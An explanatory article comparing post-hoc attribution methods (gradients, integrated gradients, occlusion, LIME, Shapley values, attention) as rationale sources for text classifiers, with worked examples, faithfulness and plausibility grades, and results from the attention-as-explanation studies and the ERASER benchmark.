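# How post-hoc attribution methods compare as sources of rationales for text classifiers

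## From word scores to a rationale, and how the rationale is graded

Text classification gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or supported or refuted for a factual claim. Neural networks do this well, but they return only a label and a probability, which don't show which words mattered. Post-hoc attribution methods take a trained classifier and, without changing it, score each word of an input for its contribution to the prediction. The highest-scoring words form a short extract called a rationale. Sun's thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls these extracts "highlight explanations" and lists the main families of methods behind them: gradients, the deletion or replacement of words, simple local models, Shapley values from game theory, and attention weights.

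These methods can pick out different words in the same text, and there is no record of an ordinary trained network's true reasons to check them against. Researchers therefore grade rationales indirectly, either by deleting the chosen words and measuring the change in the predicted probability or by comparing the chosen words with those that human annotators marked.

### What the classifier outputs

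A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that training has tuned. The layers of the network then mix the embeddings, and the last layer returns one raw score for each class. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{f_{c'}(x)}}$$

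Here $x$ is the text, $f_c(x)$ is the raw score of class $c$, and $p_c(x)$ is the probability of that class. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability.

An attribution method explains a single number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, uses the raw score of one class, while the deletion grades defined further down use the probability. In the formulas below, $f$ is whichever of the two the user has picked.

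The five-word review "a dull and lifeless film" and a classifier that has learned a crude rule are enough to illustrate all the methods and grades. The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 if the text contains "dull" or "lifeless" or both, and 0.5 otherwise. The review gets 0.9, and would still get 0.9 if only one of the two words were removed.

### Cutting the rationale

Suppose a method gives the five words the scores 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to turn such scores into an extract. The top-k rule takes the $k$ highest-scoring words wherever they appear, so with $k = 2$ it returns "dull" and "lifeless". The contiguous rule takes the $k$ consecutive words with the highest total. With $k = 2$, all four possible spans tie at 0.2 and none contains both words. With $k = 3$, the rule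 returns "dull and lifeless", with a total of 0.4. A span is easier to read than scattered words but includes some filler.

The scores do not determine how large $k$ should be. Jain and colleagues set it as a share of the text, 10% for medical trial abstracts and 30% for film reviews, close to the shares that human annotators had marked (10% and 31%). In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) similarly set $k$ for each dataset to the average length of the human rationales.

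Jain and colleagues cut rationales to train a second classifier on the extracts alone. This classifier has no other input, so each extract is a faithful account of its input by construction. A post-hoc rationale has no such guarantee, because the original classifier had the entire text as input and the rationale is a hypothesis about which part of it affected the prediction.

### Gradient methods

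The plain gradient of a token is the derivative of the class score with respect to the token's embedding $e_i$:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial e_i}$$

This is a vector with one component for each of the $D$ numbers in the embedding, and each component gives the rate at which $f$ changes as that number increases. One forward pass (running the network on the text) and one backward pass (working back from the output to the input) give the gradients of all tokens, however long the text.

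A rationale needs one number per token, so the user must collapse the vector. The two common ways are the mean and the L2 norm, which is the vector's length:

$$s_i^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} g_{i,d} \qquad\qquad s_i^{\text{L2}} = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D} g_{i,d}^{\,2}}$$

The mean and the L2 norm can rank the same tokens in opposite orders, because positive and negative gradient components cancel only in the mean. If one token has the gradient (3, −3) and another has (1, 1), their means are 0 and 1, so the second token ranks first. Their L2 norms are about 4.24 and 1.41, so the first token ranks first. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, ran every gradient method in both versions and found that the choice substantially changed the methods' rankings.

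A mean can be negative, for a token that counts against the class, while an L2 norm or an absolute value discards the sign. In "a dull but charming film", the word "charming" presumably lowers the probability of "negative". It may still enter the rationale for "negative" under an unsigned score, because its influence is large, but a signed score will put it at the bottom of the list. Which is better depends on whether the reader wants the words that supported the label or all the words that affected it.

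**Gradient times input** multiplies each component of the gradient by the matching number in the embedding. The sum of the products is a signed score:

$$s_i = \sum_{d=1}^{D} e_{i,d}\, g_{i,d}$$

Averaging the products instead of summing them divides every score by $D$, which doesn't change their order. Taking the L2 norm of the products gives unsigned scores. Both variants still need only one forward and one backward pass.

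Both scores depend on the slope of $f$ at the input itself, and this causes trouble where the function has gone flat. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises $f$ by about 0.993, yet the slope at 1 is about 0.034, so the gradient makes the feature look almost irrelevant. The dull-and-lifeless classifier has the same defect. To take gradients at all, one has to smooth its rule, for instance by letting $a$ and $b$ stand for the degree to which "dull" and "lifeless" are present, from 0 to 1:

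$$p = 0.5 + 0.4\,\bigl(1 - (1-a)(1-b)\bigr)$$

This gives 0.9 when $a$ or $b$ is 1 and 0.5 when both are 0. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $0.4(1-b)$, which is 0 when "lifeless" is present ($b = 1$). By symmetry, when both words are present, both get a gradient of 0, so gradient times input is also 0.

**Integrated gradients**, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight line. The line runs from a baseline input $e'$, which stands for the absence of information, to the real input $e$:

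$$s_i = \sum_{d=1}^{D} (e_{i,d} - e'_{i,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(e' + \alpha(e - e')\bigr)}{\partial e_{i,d}}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over $K$ points on the line approximates the integral. Sarpong and Commey give 20 to 300 as the typical range for $K$, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Gradient times input is the special case with a single point and a baseline of zeros. The scores of all tokens add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline input. This property is called completeness. For the smoothed classifier with neither word in the baseline, the path runs through $a = b = \alpha$, and each word gets $\int_0^1 0.4(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.2$. The two scores add up to 0.4, the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

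The result depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2, while with a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both splits are valid, because each divides up the change in $f$ from a different starting point. Choosing a baseline is awkward for text, because the usual all-zeros baseline and the points between it and a real word's embedding don't correspond to any word in the vocabulary.

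### Methods that remove words

Apart from attention, the remaining scoring methods run the classifier on altered texts and compare the outputs, so they need no access to the network's internals.

**Occlusion** takes out one token at a time:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token $i$. Some implementations delete the token, and others replace it with a placeholder; Atanasova and colleagues use the value zero. Scoring a text of $n$ tokens takes $n + 1$ forward passes. In the example, removing either "dull" or "lifeless" leaves the other in place, and the probability stays at 0.9. Occlusion therefore scores both words 0, the same as "a", "and" and "film", so any rationale taken from these scores depends only on how the software breaks ties.

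**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016), removes many random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. A mask $z$ holds a 1 for each token that stays and a 0 for each that goes, and $x_z$ is the text that remains. LIME draws $M$ masks and looks for the coefficients $\phi$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\Bigl(f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i\Bigr)^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

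The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for masks that stay closer to the original text, and the penalty $\Omega$ is smaller for explanations with fewer non-zero coefficients. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the score of token $i$. Computing the scores takes $M$ forward passes.

LIME's scores in the example depend on how the masks are weighted. If all masks count equally and there is no penalty, "dull" and "lifeless" each get 0.2, with a constant $\phi_0$ of 0.6. The linear model then predicts 1.0 for the full review, where the classifier gives 0.9, so completeness fails. If nearly all the weight lies on masks that remove a single word, both scores shrink towards 0, the score occlusion gives each word.

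**Shapley values** come from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a group's winnings among its members. Write $v(S)$ for the classifier's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ for the set of all $n$ tokens. The score of token $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$ when the tokens are added in random order. The score is therefore the average change in the output when token $i$ is added. In the example, whichever of the two words is added first raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and the other then adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.2. Shapley values also satisfy completeness, and the scores add up to 0.4.

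Computing the exact sum requires the output for every subset of tokens, which means 32 texts for the five-word review and over a million for a sentence of 20 tokens. Shapley value sampling instead draws $P$ random orders of the tokens, adds the tokens one by one in each order, and averages the changes, which takes about $P \cdot n$ forward passes. The estimate is right on average, and its variance is proportional to $1/P$. With a single order, it would give one of the two words 0.4 and the other 0, even though both play the same role in the classifier's rule.

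**KernelSHAP**, from Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), reaches the same values through LIME's kind of regression. It drops the penalty and weights each mask by

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of tokens that stay. The weight is infinite for the empty text and for the full text, so the regression must fit those two exactly. For the two words that matter in the example, the constraints are $\phi_0 = 0.5$ and a total of 0.4, and the best fit splits the total into 0.2 and 0.2. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression over all masks returns the exact Shapley values. With a sample of $M$ masks it returns an approximation. Sarpong and Commey's table of costs lists $M$ times the number of features for this method, though the regression as they write it runs the model once per mask, which makes $M$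 forward passes against a single reference text.

All of these methods need a convention for representing an absent word. The software may delete the word, replace it with a placeholder, or fill the gap with words from other texts and average the results. According to Sarpong and Commey, this is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-style attribution. If a classifier saw only whole reviews in training, its output on a review with half its words removed may reflect the unfamiliar input as much as the missing words.

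### Attention weights

Transformer networks such as BERT, a widely used language model that researchers adapt into classifiers, compute attention weights in the course of every prediction. In each layer, every position takes in information from the other positions in proportion to weights that add up to 1, and several sets of weights, called heads, operate side by side. BERT also places a special marker at the start of the text, and the classification layer reads its decision from that position. Jain and colleagues turn these weights into word scores as follows. They take the weights from the start marker to each token in the second-to-last layer, average them over the $H$ heads, and add up the pieces of each word $w$:

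$$s_w = \sum_{i \in w} \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{(h)}_{\text{start},\,i}$$

Attention scores need no computation beyond a single forward pass. Unlike the other scores, they are never negative, and they are the same whichever class one wants to explain. By the second-to-last layer, each position already holds information from its neighbours, so a large weight on "film" may reflect what came from "dull". Two networks could also follow the rule in the example exactly and have different attention weights. Their gradients and integrated gradients would be the same, because these depend only on the function that the network computes.

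The next table shows how much computation each method needs for two text lengths: 16 tokens, the average in e-SNLI (a dataset of sentence pairs in the ERASER benchmark), and 774, the average for the benchmark's film reviews. The illustrative settings are 50 points for integrated gradients, 1,000 masks for LIME and KernelSHAP, and 25 random orders for Shapley sampling.

| Method | Sign of the score | Model passes | At 16 tokens | At 774 tokens |
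|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | signed (mean) or unsigned (L2) | 1 forward and backward | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | signed (sum or mean) or unsigned (L2) | 1 forward and backward | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | signed | K forward and backward | 50 | 50 |
| Occlusion | signed | n + 1 forward | 17 | 775 |
| LIME | signed | M forward | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shapley sampling | signed | about P × n forward | 400 | 19,350 |
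| KernelSHAP | signed | M forward | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attention | unsigned | 1 forward | 1 | 1 |

LIME and KernelSHAP can use the same number of masks for a text of any length, but longer texts generally need more masks for reliable scores. A regression on a 774-token review has 775 unknowns, and 1,000 masks are barely enough to estimate them.

### Grading by deletion

DeYoung and colleagues grade a rationale $r$ with two numbers. Let $p$ be the probability of the class that the classifier predicts on the full text, $x \setminus r$ the text without the rationale, and $r$ on its own the rationale without the rest of the text. Then

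$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the classifier became less confident in its prediction when the rationale was removed. Sufficiency should be low, which means the rationale alone was enough to maintain that confidence. The name "sufficiency" often confuses readers at first, since a high score indicates an insufficient rationale. Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the classifier became more confident in its prediction after the rationale was removed.

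In the example, the one-word rationale "dull" keeps the probability at 0.9 on its own, so its sufficiency is 0, which is perfect. Removing it also leaves the probability at 0.9, so its comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible for this classifier. The two grades conflict because "dull" is enough for the prediction but not necessary, since the text also contains "lifeless". The two-word rationale "dull, lifeless" has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4, the best possible on both.

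The conflict reverses for a classifier with the opposite rule, which gives "negative" 0.9 only if the text contains both "not" and "good", and 0.5 otherwise. For the text "not good", the one-word rationale "good" has a comprehensiveness of 0.4, the best possible, and a sufficiency of 0.4, the worst possible. Occlusion now gives each word 0.4, which adds up to 0.8 although the probability rises by only 0.4. Shapley values again give each word 0.2, so they are identical for a classifier that needs only one of the words and one that needs both. A single score per word cannot show this difference, which is one reason for the explanations Sun describes with scores for pairs or groups of tokens.

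Length matters because more words can only help a rationale in this example. The whole review, offered as its own rationale, gets a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0, as good as the two words that do the work. A fair comparison must hold the length equal across methods, but any single length can favour one of them by accident. With $k = 1$, no rationale whatever gets a comprehensiveness above 0 here, and "dull" ties with "film". DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average over several lengths. They rank the tokens by score and compute

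$$\frac{1}{B+1}\sum_{k=0}^{B}\bigl(p(x) - p(x\setminus r_k)\bigr)$$

where $r_1$ to $r_5$ hold the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, $B$ is 5, and $r_0$ is empty. Sufficiency gets the same treatment. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC.

In the example, averaged over all lengths from one word to five, an order that starts "dull, lifeless" has a comprehensiveness of 0.32, and one that starts "dull, film, lifeless" has 0.24. Both have an average sufficiency of 0, because "dull" comes first in each and is enough on its own to produce the prediction. An order that puts "dull" and "lifeless" last has an average comprehensiveness of 0.08 and an average sufficiency of 0.24. Averaged comprehensiveness distinguishes all three orders, but averaged sufficiency is unaffected by how words are ranked after the first useful one.

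Percentages work less well on short texts. In a film review of 774 tokens, the five steps come to roughly 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 tokens. In a sentence pair of 16 tokens, 1% and 5% are both less than one token, so the average depends on how the software rounds. Atanasova and colleagues instead mask 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, and track the fall in the classifier's performance over the whole test set rather than the fall in one probability.

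Both grades need a baseline for comparison. DeYoung and colleagues score random orderings alongside the real methods and average them over 10 runs. For the five-word review, a random two-word rationale has an average comprehensiveness of 0.04 and an average sufficiency of 0.12, so a method has to beat those figures to be useful. The maximum possible score also depends on the classifier. No method can exceed 0.4 on this one, because the probability never falls below 0.5, whereas a classifier that falls to 0.1 without its key words allows 0.8. This makes raw averages from different classifiers hard to compare, and normalised AOPC rescales the scores to address the problem.

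### Grading against human marks

The other kind of grade leaves the classifier out and compares the rationale with the words that annotators marked as evidence for the label. Token F1 combines precision, the share of the rationale's words that the annotators also marked, with recall, the share of the annotators' words that the rationale contains:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

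If the annotators marked "dull" and "lifeless", the rationale "dull" has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. The table gives the deletion grades and F1 for several rationales for the same review.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Token F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| film | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| dull, film | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
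| dull, lifeless | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| dull and lifeless | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| the whole review | 0.4 | 0 | 0.57 |

F1 is lower when a rationale includes unnecessary words, which the deletion grades don't penalize. DeYoung and colleagues also use a looser measure for spans, which counts two spans as a match if they share more than half of the words they cover together.

Average precision grades the whole ranking and needs no cut-off. It is the mean of the precision values at each token the annotators marked, counting down from the highest-scored token. A ranking that starts "dull, lifeless" gets 1. A ranking that starts "dull, film, lifeless" has a precision of 1 at the first marked word and 2/3 at the second, so it gets 0.83. Occlusion gives all five words a score of 0, so if the software treats the tie as one group, it gets 0.4, the share of marked words in the text. Atanasova and colleagues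 average this metric over a dataset and report it as mean average precision. DeYoung and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures nearly the same thing.

These grades depend on how thoroughly the annotators marked the evidence, and annotators often stop once they have marked enough to support the label. If they had marked only "dull", a rationale with both words would lose half its precision for including a word that the classifier does use. DeYoung and colleagues note that human rationales are generally sufficient for the label but may not be complete, so they collected exhaustive marks for part of the benchmark.

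### Why faithfulness and human agreement are separate questions

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Agreement with human marks measures plausibility, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency are attempts to measure faithfulness. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a classifier might learn from a chance pattern in its training data to call any review containing the word "film" negative. The faithful rationale for "a dull and lifeless film" is then "film", which has a token F1 of 0 if people marked "dull" and "lifeless". A method that returned those two words would score 1 but hide the classifier's fault from the user.

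Jacovi and Goldberg go further, arguing that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because they would not need the explanation if they understood the model. Human marks and correct labels rest on assumptions about what the model should do, but an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

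Testing whether an explanation improves people's decisions also does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users spot errors, but every one would be unfaithful. Sun treats this kind of benefit as a separate dimension, utility, alongside plausibility and faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation, and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

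It is still reasonable to report human agreement. Atanasova and colleagues assume that users will find explanations with high agreement easier to follow, but they accept that agreement does not show whether the scores explain the prediction, so it is poor evidence about the classifier.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the deletion grades to the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They call this the linearity assumption and do not endorse it. The little review violates it because the contribution of "dull" depends entirely on whether "lifeless" is present. A poor comprehensiveness score for "dull" therefore reflects redundancy in the text and doesn't prove that the classifier ignored the word.

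Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that classifying explanations as strictly faithful or unfaithful is of little use, since every explanation simplifies the model and someone can always find a counter-example. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A method might then be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

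## Attention, gradients and LIME in the first comparisons, 2019 to 2020

By 2019 many researchers were colouring the words of a text by attention weight and presenting the result as the reason for a prediction. Three papers from that year tested whether attention weights justify this, and the ERASER benchmark then compared attention with gradients and LIME on the same classifiers. Most of the classifiers in these studies were recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, a design that transformers have largely displaced.

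The typical classifier was a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network). It reads the text one word at a time in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each position $t$, a vector that depends on the word there and potentially on every other word. The attention layer gives each position a weight $\alpha_t$. With two classes, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\;\theta\cdot h_t\Bigr)$$

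where $\theta$ is a vector learned in training and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The weights multiply hidden states, but a coloured text displays them as if they belonged to the words.

### Attention against gradients and leave-one-out

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's influence, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested both expectations on seven binary classification datasets and on question-answering and sentence-pair tasks. They ranked the words of each test text by attention weight, by gradient, and by the change in output after removing the word (leave-one-out, which is occlusion without the sign). Their gradient score equals the absolute value of gradient times input, computed with the attention weights held fixed.

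Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the same words agree. It is the share of word pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, the average tau between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means they agreed on about two pairs in three, where chance would give one in two. Across the seven datasets, the averages ran from 0.08, for newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, to 0.47, for hospital discharge summaries labelled for diabetes. The averages between attention and leave-one-out were similar, from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either did with attention, with tau higher by more than 0.2 on average.

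Jain and Wallace then replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. The tau between attention and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the same seven datasets. This suggests that the disagreement arose mainly because the recurrent layer mixes information across words.

Kendall's tau compares every pair of words, even pairs in which neither word matters. Jain and Wallace accept that this noise may lower the correlations they report, and that agreement could be strong among the top few words, the only ones a rationale uses. They reply that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, but it did not. They also concede that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is ground truth, so a low correlation alone does not establish which ranking is wrong.

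The second experiment changed only the weights $\alpha_t$ and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in the output, which was often small even where a few words had held most of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the substitute weights were highest on "was", but the network's output was 0.01 with both.

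Such substitutes exist because, in the formula above, the prediction depends only on a weighted average of the numbers $\theta\cdot h_t$. Suppose that in "a dull and lifeless film" the recurrent layer has spread the negative signal, so that $\theta\cdot h_t$ is 3 at both "dull" and "film". Moving all the weight from "dull" to "film" then leaves the probability of "negative" at 0.95.

The diabetes summaries were an exception. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the summary clearly indicated the diagnosis.

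### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layer that computes them and solved for new ones separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search had 179 weights it could adjust to reproduce a single output. No trained network had produced the substitutes, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one of several possible explanations, so finding another does not make it false.

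Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on recurrent classifiers. In the first, they set all attention weights equal and retrained. The F1 score for the positive class barely changed on two news datasets (0.964 to 0.960, and 0.942 to 0.934), so attention contributed almost nothing there, and they dropped both datasets. On the diabetes data, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In the second test, they retrained the same classifier with eight random seeds to measure how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied little on short film-review sentences (the SST dataset) but considerably on summaries without a diabetes label, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries less surprising.

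For the third test they built a plain network that sees each word without its neighbours, and forced it to combine the words with weights taken from elsewhere. The fourth supplied one set of those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network, an "adversary", to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention weights away. Its loss for each text was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

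where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. TVD is the gap between their predictions, KL is a measure of how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. The table gives the plain network's F1 under each set of weights.

| Weights given to the plain network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
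| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's attention weights helped a network that had no access to context, so they contain information about which words are useful for the task. This does not show that the BiLSTM based its own predictions on those words.

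The adversaries also give some support to Jain and Wallace. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary that matched the original model's F1 with clearly different attention weights, though these were less extreme than the ones the text-by-text search had found. The IMDB adversary in the table scored 0.905 as a classifier, against 0.902 for the original, yet its weights helped the plain network less than equal weights did. A classifier's accuracy therefore does not show that its attention weights pick out useful words.

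Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention can serve as an explanation depends on if one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advised caution to anyone seeking the one true, faithful explanation. They later wrote the 2020 paper on classifiers trained only on extracts with Jain and Wallace.

### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding standard, testing only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, not how those states relate to the words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. They used four datasets with five or ten classes each (Yahoo questions and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews). They also varied the network, placing attention over words or sentences and using a recurrent layer, a convolutional layer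 (which mixes only close neighbours) or no layer below it.

Erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of texts neither changed the label. This is partly because several sentences in a text, such as a question about sport, may each be enough to classify it.

Serrano and Smith therefore erased items from the top of a ranking downwards until the label changed, on the view that a better ranking needs fewer erasures. They compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the predicted class's probability $d$ with respect to each attention weight, and the product of the two, now often called scaled attention:

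$$s_i = \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

Attention often beat random order but did much worse than the gradient. In all 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In ten of those models, it needed fewer on more than half of all texts. Scaled attention often did slightly better than the gradient. In models with no layer to mix the words, plain attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result for their simple encoder.

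In 14 of the 24 models, the item ranked first by the gradient changed the label less often than the item ranked first by attention. Ranking by attention multiplied by the gradient gave a first item that changed the label more often than attention's did in all 24. This favours the product over either measure alone for rationales of only a few items.

The test favors scaled attention, however, because scaled attention approximates the quantity the test measures. When a weight drops from $\alpha_i$ to 0, the probability falls by roughly $\alpha_i$ times the gradient, ignoring the rescaling of the other weights. The result also concerns hidden states. In recurrent models with attention over words, the predicted label often stayed the same after a large share of the weights was removed, apparently because the recurrent layer had copied the signal to many positions.

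### The same classifier under three methods

In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues applied attention, simple gradients and LIME to one trained classifier per dataset and evaluated the resulting word scores on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and agreement with human-marked rationales. The classifier passed the text through BERT, a BiLSTM and a single attention layer, so the attention scores come from that last layer rather than BERT's own heads. The comparison covers the five datasets that used this design: film reviews, claims checked against sources (FEVER), reading comprehension (MultiRC), commonsense questions (CoS-E) and sentence pairs (e-SNLI). Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are measured by deleting words, are reported as AOPC scores, and agreement is reported as the area under the precision-recall curve.

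| Dataset | Grade | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| | Agreement (higher is better) | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | Comprehensiveness | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
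| | Agreement | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | Comprehensiveness | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| | Agreement | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | Comprehensiveness | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| | Agreement | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
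| | Sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |
| | Agreement | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

LIME leads on both deletion grades, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for all five datasets. Its comprehensiveness score is more than three times the gradient's on FEVER and more than twice on MultiRC and e-SNLI. On film reviews, its lead over attention in sufficiency is only 0.004, which is too small to mean much when the table gives one figure per method and no spread over seeds. LIME also has an advantage somewhat like the one scaled attention has in the erasure test, because LIME and the grades both work by deleting words.

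Second place depends on the metric, since the gradient beats attention on comprehensiveness for every dataset, while attention beats the gradient on sufficiency for every dataset except e-SNLI. Most of these sufficiency gaps are about 0.01. Attention's comprehensiveness is barely above random on FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, and its sufficiency on e-SNLI is worse than random.

DeYoung and colleagues took the agreement scores as a sign that attention gives plausible but unfaithful rationales. Attention scores highest on film reviews, MultiRC and CoS-E, but LIME leads on FEVER and e-SNLI. On CoS-E, attention is only 0.012 above random, and the other two methods score below random. The evidence that attention's rationales are plausible is therefore fairly strong on film reviews and weak on CoS-E.

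Attention's most striking agreement scores come from two datasets of very long documents, where DeYoung and colleagues used older word vectors called GloVe instead of BERT. Attention scored 0.506 on medical trial reports and 0.525 on BoolQ's yes/no questions, while no other method scored above 0.08. But removing the words attention ranked highest changed the predicted probability by an average of only −0.002 and 0.010, respectively. The classifiers were also poor, with F1 scores of 0.429 and 0.471, so a user would have seen convincing highlights from a model that was often wrong and hardly depended on the highlighted words.

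### Attention after 2020

Researchers then tried to make attention more faithful. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists training with human guidance, sparse weights that are exactly zero for most words, and corrections for the length of the vectors that the weights multiply. It also relays the question of why anyone should work on this when methods designed to score input words already exist. One answer was that attention takes less compute, but scaled attention needs a backward pass, as gradient times input does. Attention weights can also be manipulated. DeYoung and colleagues cite 2020 work in which Danish Pruthi and colleagues showed that a model can easily learn deceptive weights.

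*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) takes the erasure tests as evidence that an attention weight multiplied by its gradient predicts a word's importance better than the weight alone. That evidence comes from recurrent and convolutional networks, and Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention might behave differently.

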